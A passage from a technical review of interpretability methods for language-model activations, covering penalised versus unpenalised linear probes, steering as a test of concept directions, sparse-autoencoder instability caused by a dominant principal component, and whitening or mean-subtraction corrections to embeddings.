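Testing on held-out names identifies the bad probe in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues trained on 80% of the names, the unpenalised probe's loss was 0.05 on those names and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. Overfitting alone should raise the unpenalised probe's loss to about 0.39.

In the Markov network, the unpenalised probe had a lower held-out loss than the ridge probe (0.00043 compared with 0.0049) but almost no effect on the output, so choosing by held-out loss would select the wrong probe. Sampling noise can't be the cause in the main experiment, because the data contain every possible sequence up to the maximum length. Some low-variance components must covary slightly with the belief state for another reason, and the regression inflates that covariance as it would inflate sampling noise.

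In this network, a single component holds 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight, and its variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ is around the size of rounding error. The activations come from the final layer normalisation, which leaves one direction with no variance, so this component may be that direction. If so, dropping components with practically zero variance before fitting would remove most of the problem here, but it would not help with the low but ordinary variances in Llama.

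Two further checks in Llama fit the noise explanation. Emneby and colleagues computed the principal components from half of the names and measured each component's covariance with birth year on the other half. Of the 4,096 covariances, 3,976 were within three standard errors of zero. Only about 11 of the other 120 would be expected by chance, so roughly 110 components probably carry some real information about birth year.

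They also interchanged single components and found that most of the unpenalised probe's weight was on components that hardly affect the answer. Such components could still have an effect in combination, so they used DAS to search the space spanned by the most heavily weighted ones. The search found no effective direction in either network. It was close to complete for the Markov network, where seven components hold over 99.9% of the squared weight. In Llama, it covered 100 components with only 34.8% of the squared weight, so the result there rules out much less.

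### High variance is not the goal

The ridge direction in Llama has a variance of 3.83, about 180 times that of the unpenalised direction but still below the layer's average per dimension. PC1 has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, and alone raises the average to at least 6.2. The ridge direction has almost no component along PC1.

The penalty mainly shrinks the probe's weights on components whose variance is well below λ/n, which is 10,000/8,000 = 1.25 here. It does not by itself pull the probe towards PC1. Even with a very strong penalty, the probe gives no weight, apart from sampling error, to a high-variance component that is unrelated to the target.

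Increasing λ raised the probe loss steadily in both networks, while the intervention loss fell and then rose again. The angles in the toy table show the same pattern. At low λ the noise comes from the axis with almost no variance, and at high λ it comes from the high-variance axis. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by its effect under intervention rather than by maximising variance, which would make the penalty too strong.

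The theory covers only regression on numerical targets, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers. The language-model evidence comes from one property in one model, and even the best directions give only partial control. The theory also shows that an unpenalised probe is prone to picking up noise, but it does not guarantee that a penalised one will find what the model uses.

An interchange can also mislead, because an embedding given a normal value along v may still have abnormal values along other axes. In the toy data with λ/n = 0.01, exchanging the concept between two embeddings also moves the near-silent coordinate by about 0.25, or 25 standard deviations. If a network reacts to such values, the intervention can succeed through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. Emneby and colleagues copied only values that real activations take along v, which limits this risk but doesn't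 remove it.

### Decoding weights and signal patterns

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when reading brain activity from many sensors. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal never reaches the second sensor. A sensor can therefore have a large weight because it helps cancel noise, even if it records none of the signal.

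For a single score wᵀx, the pattern is proportional to Σw, the covariance matrix times the weights. This equals the covariance of each coordinate with the score. Applied to LDA weights, it returns the difference of means. If Δ is that difference and p the share of one class, then Σ = Σ_W + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, and

Σ(Σ_W⁻¹Δ) = (1 + p(1 − p)ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δ) Δ

The bracket is just a number, so the result points along Δ.

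In a simulation with 64 sensors, Haufe and colleagues compared fitted weights with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for unpenalised logistic regression and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. After the weights were converted to patterns, it was at least 0.96 for every method. They conclude that penalties do not make weights interpretable. Their results are consistent with those of Emneby and colleagues, although the findings sound opposed, because in both studies a penalty helped but did not solve the problem. A penalty tuned for accuracy has to keep any weights that cancel real noise, since removing them would make predictions worse.

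Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same split in image networks. They added artificial concepts, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions, and compared activations with and without them to get the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the weights of a linear classifier separated the images better, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the true direction was also a difference between activations. It also measures only how the concept changes the activations, not what later layers do with the change.

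Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The pattern is the more natural choice for this because it is a displacement. However, it contains everything that differs between the classes, including properties that merely accompany the concept in the training examples. It is also vulnerable to noise along high-variance directions. Multiplying the unpenalised toy weights by the variances gives (1, 1, 0.001), which nearly removes the component on the near-silent axis but leaves as much sampling error on the loud axis as there is signal on the concept axis.

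### Steering as a test of a direction

Sadeghi and Becker ran the most direct comparison, using the family of directions from the previous section, which goes from near LDA to the difference of means as λ grows. A stronger push nearly always changes the output more, so they compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect. They measured the side effect on 200 neutral sentences as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering.

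In the main experiment, the texts used for probing differed from those used for steering. Steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times the average within-class variance, which is higher than the values that suited probing. For both this experiment and a control in which the texts matched, the next table gives the steering effect with λ equal to the average within-class variance, as a fraction of the effect of the difference of means.

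| Concept | Model | Main experiment | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.54 |

For truthfulness, this λ is close to the best one for probing, so the best probe is usually a weak steering direction. For sentiment, the table can understate how well the best probe steers. In the main experiment, the most accurate sentiment probes had a λ of 1 to 3 times the average, and their steering effect was 0.99 to 1.11 times that of the difference of means. With matched texts, the best λ for probing sentiment was 3 to 32 times the average.

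Most directions in the table steer weakly because their cosine with the difference of means is low (0.25 to 0.46 in the main experiment), and the side-effect limit allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The clearest exception is truthfulness in Gemma with matched texts. Gemma's difference of means contains a large component that helps neither probing nor steering, and a moderate λ probably removes some of it. Even there, steering worked best with λ at 3 to 10 times the average within-class variance, which is larger than the best λ for probing.

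It is less clear whether an intermediate direction steers better than the difference of means. For sentiment, its effect was 27% to 56% larger in the main experiment, but with matched texts the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. There is stronger evidence that the best steering direction is either the same as the best probing direction or closer to the difference of means. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in a sweep over ten depths.

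The type of intervention also affects which direction looks best. Adding a vector only requires a direction that changes the activation in the right way. An interchange uses the same direction to read a value from the source and write it into the base, so noise in the reading matters too. In the toy data, the estimated difference of means is 45 degrees from the concept axis, but adding it always moves the concept coordinate the right way. Two embeddings typically differ by 14 on the loud axis, so an interchange along the same direction would shift the concept coordinate by about 7 at random, much more than the intended shift of 1. Interchange tests may therefore favour a smaller λ than steering tests do.

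Adding a vector changes both the length of an activation and its angle to the concept direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied length and angle separately in seven language models. Probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on the originals, and probes given only the length stayed near chance. But activation length still affected the quality of the text. At high steering strengths, allowing a modest increase in length lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. Two directions can therefore damage the text by different amounts for reasons unrelated to the concept, so researchers need to report the change in length for the test to be fair.

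Random directions are the usual control. In a test of a direction for correct answers, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a change of 9.1 percentage points from steering along the learned direction, against −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for an orthogonal one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) scales its random vectors to the same length as the steering vector. A random direction is still a weak control, because in the 2,048 dimensions of that paper's model it is nearly perpendicular to any given direction the model uses. A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels would be a stricter control, since it would favour the same parts of the spectrum as the real probe.

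However, steering in a random direction can also change a model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know". On questions where a model's wrong answers were inconsistent, the difference of means raised the share of these responses by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so part of the apparent effect came from disturbing answers that were already unstable.

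A single failed steering test is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The effect of a single vector varied between prompts and was sometimes the opposite of the intended one. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples separated well along the difference of means. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a successful test doesn't show that the tested direction is the only one that works.

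### Low variance in a different spectrum

These results are compatible with the finding that concept directions favour the low-variance end of the output-embedding spectrum. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), another version of that work, reports that concept directions lie further towards that end than random directions in 13 of 17 models. That spectrum reflects a direction's effect on the next-token scores, whereas a ridge probe's formula uses the variance of the activations. A direction can therefore have substantial activation variance and still lie near the bottom of the output-embedding spectrum.

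The layers also differ. Emneby and colleagues edited layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, where a change can affect the answer through all the later layers, not only through its dot product with the output embeddings. So penalising a probe at that layer does not suppress a concept merely because the concept ranks low in the output-embedding spectrum.

Acharya and colleagues suggest steering with only the low-variance part of a concept vector to protect fluency. At steering strengths where neither part raised perplexity more than elevenfold, the high-variance part harmed fluency more in four of five models. They chose this cutoff after seeing the results, and they did not test whether the low-variance part alone produces the intended change in meaning.

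### What to ask for, in order

The cheap checks come first, since a probe that fails them may not be worth an intervention.

1. Look for held-out performance and the strength of the penalty. Poor performance is a reason to refit, but good performance says little about use, as the Markov network shows.
2. Compare the variance along the probe's direction with that of the principal components, and refit the probe on separate halves of the data. If most of the weight lies on components with very little variance and the two directions disagree, the probe has probably fitted noise. Agreement does not rule out a stable but unused correlation.
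3. Check the angle between the weights and the difference of means. If it is large, the weights may be good for reading the concept but poor for changing it, so the intervention should include both directions and several values of λ between them.
4. Ask for an intervention on examples that played no part in fitting the direction or choosing λ. The output should move to the value that the concept predicts, and not merely change.
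5. Ask for control directions with the same side effect, including one fitted to shuffled labels.
6. If the claim is that the model needs the direction, look for an ablation. *Steering the Language Axis* sets the component along its direction to the average value and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Steering shows only that a direction can influence the output.
7. If the interventions fail, ask whether the researchers tried a stronger penalty, the difference of means, and other layers and prompts before concluding that the model does not use the concept.

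## Training sparse autoencoders on activations with one dominant direction

A dominant first principal component (PC1) makes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) look more accurate than it is. It also fills the list of most important features with ones that a second training run does not find. Removing PC1 before training and adding it back afterwards largely fixes the second problem, but it improves probing and interpretability much less.

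### The objective and its usual scores

An SAE converts an activation x into a long list z of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = TopK(ReLU(W(x − μ) + b))

x̂ = μ + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m

Training adjusts the weights W, the constants b and the directions d₁, …, d_m to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², while keeping each direction at length 1. A feature is one of these directions together with its entry in z, called the feature's activation. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The TopK rule, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied to language-model activations at scale, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Another common type of SAE uses ReLU without TopK and adds an L1 penalty, λ(z₁ + … + z_m), to the squared error, which pushes feature activations towards zero.

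Researchers usually judge the reconstruction by variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance. They judge a single feature by ablation importance, which is how much the next-token loss rises when they set the feature's activation to zero and pass the altered reconstruction to the language model.

In the toy data, an SAE that reproduces only the dominant direction doesn't capture the concept at all, yet it explains 98.8% of the variance. Its average squared error is 1.25, out of a total variance of 101.25.

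The size of this distortion follows from splitting the error into two parts. Let w be the PC1 share, and let U be the fraction of variance left unexplained. Then

U_total = w · U_PC1 + (1 − w) · U_rest

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero, and U_rest / U_total is approximately 1/(1 − w). For the toy data this factor is 81. Delisle and Tan measured both quantities in nine language models, and the formula was accurate to within 0.2%. The table shows four of the models.

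| Model | PC1 share | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 890 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE has the highest variance explained of the four SAEs, and the Gemma SAE has the lowest. But the Gemma SAE is clearly more accurate than the Qwen SAE outside PC1.

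Some published SAEs have the same problem. The median factor is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, and 99 for Qwen Scope if the evaluation includes every token. Qwen Scope's developers excluded extremely long vectors from training, and excluding them from the evaluation too lowers the factor to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the factor is 1.03 on the normalised activations they were trained on and 10.9 on the original activations. A variance-explained score is therefore hard to interpret unless the source also states which tokens were included and how the activations were scaled.

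### Important features that do not recur

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features if they start from different random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features between runs. Delisle and Tan found that in models with a dominant PC1, the features that matter most to the model recur less often than the rest.

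They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and up to 64 features could be active at once. They trained five SAEs with different random seeds for most models, and two for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A feature counts as shared with another run if that run has a feature whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7. Chance matches are practically impossible at this threshold, because random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04.

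In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models were similar, with 43 to 48 of the top 50 unmatched. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 accounts for the smallest share of the variance, the most important features recurred more often than the rest. Recurrence also varied by layer. In Pythia-1.4B, only 8% of the top 50 features were shared between runs at layer 12, where PC1 accounts for 93% of the variance, but 96% were shared at the last layer, where it accounts for 11%.

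The problem affects only the top-ranked features. Across the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more likely to recur, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19.

This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), who concluded in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that reproducible features matter most. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and switched off random samples of features. Switching off stable features did far more damage than switching off four times as many unstable ones. But random samples provide little information about the top 50 features out of thousands, and switching off many features together can do less harm than switching off one, for reasons given below. Their SAEs also explained only 89% of the variance, far below the 99.6% that is easy to reach in GPT-2 when PC1 dominates, so massive activations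 probably mattered less in their data.

### Why TopK allows many versions of PC1

Suppose a toy embedding lies one standard deviation above the mean on the dominant axis and at the mean on the other two. After centring, it is (10, 0, 0). The table shows three ways to rebuild it exactly.

| Features | Activations | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| (0.2, 0.98, 0) and (0.2, −0.98, 0) | 25 each | 50 |
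| (0.2, 0, 0.98) and (0.2, 0, −0.98) | 25 each | 50 |

In each pair, the components outside the dominant direction cancel. If k is at least 2, the TopK objective has the same value for all these solutions, because it limits only how many features are active, not how large their activations are. The random initial weights can therefore determine which solution the SAE learns. The absolute cosine similarity between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other is only 0.04, so if two runs learn different pairs, neither feature in one pair matches a feature in the other.

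The same cancellation makes ablation overstate a feature's importance. Removing one feature of the first pair leaves (5, ±24.5, 0), an error of length 25, whereas removing both leaves an error of length 10. Removing just one also moves the embedding 24.5 along the concept axis, about 22 standard deviations, so a researcher could easily conclude that the feature represents the concept, although it serves only to build the loud signal in the SAE's reconstruction.

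Delisle and Tan proved that infinitely many such solutions exist when PC1 is the only signal. Consistent with this, each SAE they trained contained 38 to 106 features partly aligned with PC1, about 1% of the active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of these recurred in another run. They also removed only the component of each top-50 feature orthogonal to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. Depending on the model, this caused 71% to 107% as much damage as removing the whole features.

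A sparse autoencoder needs two features to represent PC1 directly, one for each sign, because feature activations cannot be negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that most features active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction.

### The effect of an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty removes the tie because it increases with the sum of the activations. In the example, the penalty is 10 for the aligned feature and 50 for each pair. Delisle and Tan proved that perfectly aligned features always have the lowest penalty when PC1 is the only signal.

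Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty but no TopK shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 features in all eight models tested.

Replacing TopK can make reconstruction worse. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of features in an L1-trained SAE almost never recurred, compared with 9.8% under TopK at similar sparsity, but the L1-trained SAE explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK one. In Delisle and Tan's experiment, adding a small penalty to TopK avoided this loss in reconstruction, though they tested the combination in only a few models.

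With the penalty, different runs on GPT-2 divided PC1 among many features in similar ways, whereas the proof suggests they would gather it into one or two. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, and the share of them that recurred across runs rose from 3% to 72%. They still made up 73% of the top 50.

Some of the instability also depends on how researchers measure importance. Delisle and Tan repeated the ranking for the unpenalised SAEs, replacing each nonzero activation with another nonzero value of the same feature instead of zero. Sharing among the top 50 features was then 83% in GPT-2 but only 28% in Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-2, ignoring the loss at the first token, where its massive activations occur, also raised sharing from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

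### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Delisle and Tan's main repair keeps PC1 away from the SAE:

1. Compute the mean μ and the PC1 direction v from the training activations.
2. For each activation x, calculate its position along PC1, c = v · (x − μ).
3. Train the SAE to reconstruct the remainder, x − μ − cv.
4. Add cv and μ to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

The last step matters because the model relies on PC1. Replacing its value at every token with its overall average raised the loss of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.58 to 8.44. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using the average for each token position brought the loss almost back to normal, so the PC1 value these models rely on seems to depend mostly on position and very little on the text.

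The simpler repair is to keep an existing SAE's features but exclude any whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 from the importance ranking. This excluded between 0.7% and 3.9% of active features. The cutoff is rather strict for small models, since about 2% of random directions exceed it in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions.

The next table gives the percentage of features shared between runs. The last column shows how much retraining without PC1 reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1.

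| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, filtered ranking | Top 50, PC1 removed | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 6% | 78% | 73% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 47% | 48% | 82% | 81% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 49% | 13% | 87% | 83% | 1.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62% | 4% | 96% | 96% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 40% | 91% | 95% | 4.9% |
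| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 95% | 100% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 87% | 96% | 94% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 92% | 92% | 95% | 0.8% |

For this purpose, filtering the ranking works about as well as retraining. Both repairs mostly change which features reach the top of the ranking, and neither makes SAE training stable in general. After retraining without PC1, 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary was shared, about the same as before.

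Removing PC1 improved reconstruction substantially only in Qwen-2.5-7B. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs examined used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions partly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, they used only one to three such features in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen. Removing PC1 freed those features for other information. A Qwen SAE with 63 active features plus the extra number c kept 99% of the gain, so the gain did not come from adding c. Replacing Qwen's activations with their reconstructions also did 44% less damage after PC1 was removed, while the reduction in the other models was at most 11%.

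Results were weaker in DINOv2-base, an image model. Removing PC1 reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1 only from 34.3% to 33.3%, and sharing across the whole dictionary fell from 29% to 17%.

### Probing, descriptions and steering

More reproducible features are not necessarily more useful. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 SAE features at a time for four text-classification tasks. Removing PC1 changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of the eight models tested. This is unsurprising because PC1 held almost no information about these tasks. Probes on the full activations did equally well with and without it.

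The interpretability test had one language model write a description of each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. Scores for the 100 most important features rose in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three Pythia models tested, with AUROC rising from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B. AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. When the two language models swapped roles and the negative examples were harder, the gains in GPT-2 and Qwen disappeared. Scores for randomly chosen features changed little, so the improvement again comes mostly from which features the ranking selects.

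The steering test used subject–verb agreement. The researchers chose five of the top 50 features and copied their activations from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. An edit succeeded if it made the model switch between "is" and "are", and if copying the values from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not cause a switch.

| Model | Standard ranking | Filtered ranking | PC1 removed |
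|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65% | 65% | 64% |

Both repairs raised the success rate above zero in three models, but it remained low. Doubling the edit size raised success with the filtered ranking to 47% in Qwen and 73% in Pythia-1.4B, so the selected features carry relevant information. Success with the standard ranking stayed at or near zero in both models even with the larger edit.

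### Centring and features that never activate

Removing PC1 does not replace subtracting the mean. A common offset causes dead features, which never activate and so waste part of the dictionary. Without centring, a feature with weights w receives the input

w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Each activation is the sum of the mean activation and a deviation that depends on the token. If the mean is large compared with the deviations, features that point against the mean can never activate, while those that point along it are always active.

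*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measures how strongly the mean dominates the activations by γ, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 tokens, it estimates that ReLU alone leaves a fraction Φ(−4.26/γ) of features dead at the start of training, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This fraction is practically zero at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15. TopK makes the problem worse because features strongly aligned with the mean take most of the k places on every token.

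An SAE trained on activations from AlphaFold3, a protein structure model with a γ of about 15, started training with 98% of its features dead. Subtracting the mean activation reduced this to under 5%. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features under TopK was 0.89. Training can revive dead features, but only slowly, because the SAE has to learn the mean first.

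A few layers, mostly in protein and genomic models, still had many dead features after centring. Whitening eliminated these dead features, which Simon and colleagues attribute to variance concentrated in a few directions. Delisle and Tan's results are consistent with this explanation: they centred all their activations, yet removing PC1 raised the number of Qwen features active on at least about one token in 1,000 from 5,098 to 7,638.

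### Whitening before training

Whitening rescales the principal components to equal variance instead of removing one of them. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested it by training SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 features on middle-layer activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. For each model and SAE size, they trained L1 SAEs at three penalty strengths and TopK SAEs at two values of k, each with and without whitening. This gave 12 pairs of L1 SAEs and eight pairs of TopK SAEs.

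The SAEs were scored on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature can classify texts. The other two interpretability tests delete 20 features tied to some attribute. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) checks whether this corrects a biased classifier, for example one that confuses profession with gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether deleting the features for one class harms only that class's classifier.

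| Measure | L1 | L1, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preserved next-token performance | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved sparse probing by about five points for both L1-trained and TopK SAEs, but reconstruction got somewhat worse. Scores on spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) improved significantly only for the L1-trained SAEs. Their TPP score rose by 372%, but from nearly zero, and with whitening they still score below TopK SAEs trained without it on both tests.

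SCR and TPP are also poor evidence. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that SCR ranked a perfect SAE for synthetic data below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 50 or more features, TPP scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics. Sparse probing was more reliable, and the gain from whitening exceeds 3.5 points, which Chanin gives as the smallest reliable difference between two single scores.

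Removing the dominant direction probably does not explain why whitening improves sparse probing. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 and probed with one feature, accuracy fell by 0.1 points in Pythia-160M and 0.7 in Gemma-2-2B. Their layers and tasks differed, but the comparison suggests whitening helps by changing the rest of the spectrum.

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening helps TopK SAEs less than SAEs with an L1 penalty because TopK's fixed limit on active latents discards weak but informative activations. Another possible explanation is that they undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error. A TopK SAE can therefore absorb the transformation into its weights, which leaves its objective nearly unchanged. The L1 penalty applies to activations in whitened units, so whitening changes what the penalty favours.

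### Whitening compared with PC1 removal

Delisle and Tan compared the two methods on TopK SAEs with 64 numbers per token, including c. The table gives the percentage of variance left unexplained, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Outside PC1: standard | PC1 removed | Whitened | Total: standard | PC1 removed | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
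| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3 | 20.2 | 19.6 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 4.40 | 4.34 | 4.91 |

Outside PC1, the methods have nearly equal errors. Whitening always increases the total error because it makes the SAE less accurate along PC1. Removing PC1 slightly lowered the language model's loss with the reconstructed activations in three models and made no difference in Qwen.

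The similar results for Qwen may be partly due to how Delisle and Tan whitened the activations. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, they first added 0.01% of PC1's variance to every eigenvalue. In Qwen that constant is about 300 times the average variance outside PC1, so the transformation mainly shrank PC1 and left most other directions in their original proportions. Full whitening could give different results.

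The test did not cover feature sharing or sparse probing. The evidence better supports PC1 removal for ranking features by importance or putting reconstructions back into the model. Whitening is worth trying for finding a single feature that detects a known concept, if labelled examples are available to check whether it helps.

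## Correcting embeddings after training

Researchers can reduce anisotropy without retraining the model by transforming its embeddings. Corrections range from subtracting the mean to whitening, which gives every direction the same variance. Stronger corrections remove more anisotropy but can also amplify noise or delete information, and no correction makes the axes interpretable by itself.

### From subtracting the mean to whitening

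All the corrections have the form A(x − μ) and differ only in the matrix A. In the table, s_k is the standard deviation of coordinate k, and u₁, u₂, … are the principal components. U has these components as its columns, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues, so Σ = UΛUᵀ.

| Correction | A | What it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | I | Common offset | Leaves the spectrum as it was |
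| Standardizing | Diagonal, with entries 1/s_k | Also unequal variance between coordinates | Amplifies low-variance coordinates |
| Removing k top components | I − u₁u₁ᵀ − … − u_k u_kᵀ | Also all variance along those components | Deletes whatever they encode |
| PCA whitening | Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ | Offset, unequal variance and correlations | Amplifies every low-variance direction |
| ZCA whitening | UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ | The same | The same |
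| Whitening with a floor | U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ | Mostly differences between variances well above ε | Requires a choice of ε |

The next table shows the variance along each axis of the toy data after each correction. The last column repeats the calculation for the rotated toy data, in which the loud axis points equally along all three coordinates.

| Correction | Loud | Concept | Near-silent | Concept's share | Concept's share, rotated data |
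|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted | 100 | 1.25 | 0.0001 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Standardized | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 1.2% |
| PC1 removed | 0 | 1.25 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Whitened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Whitened, ε = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.926 | 0.001 | 48% | 48% |

Subtracting the mean is a sensible default because it leaves distances between embeddings unchanged. But it can't reveal information obscured by a dominant direction, and it doesn't make nearest neighbours more meaningful. Shravan subtracted the mean from the token-embedding tables of six language models before looking for each word's nearest neighbours. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, the five nearest neighbours of "run" were still the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation, rather than related words such as "running" or "runner".

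Standardizing is a good choice when a few coordinates stand out, as they do in many cosine comparisons. In the rotated data, it divides every coordinate by about 5.8, so it changes almost nothing.

Removing components is the only correction here that always destroys information. The others are invertible if no variance is zero, so an unpenalised probe with enough data could undo them. Removing PC1 works perfectly in the toy data because the loud axis is irrelevant. But suppose the language of the text shifts the mean loud value to 22 or 38, with a standard deviation of 6 within each language. The variance is still 8² + 6² = 100, and a probe can identify the language 91% of the time, but once PC1 is removed it can only guess. It is therefore worth training a probe on the components before removing them, to see whether they carry the property of interest.

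Like standardizing, whitening multiplies the low-variance axis by 100, so noise makes up a third of the average squared distance between two embeddings. The problem is worse in a real model: if 10 of 4,096 directions carry information about a property, they contribute only 0.2% of the average squared distance after whitening. Full whitening makes most sense when a later step can learn to ignore the uninformative directions, or when even the smallest eigenvalues reflect real variation.

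A floor ε limits this amplification. Directions with variance far above ε end up with variance close to 1, and those far below it end up close to 0. In the toy data, ε = 0.1 works well because it lies between the variances of the noise and the concept. With ε = 100, the loud axis would keep 97.6% of the variance.

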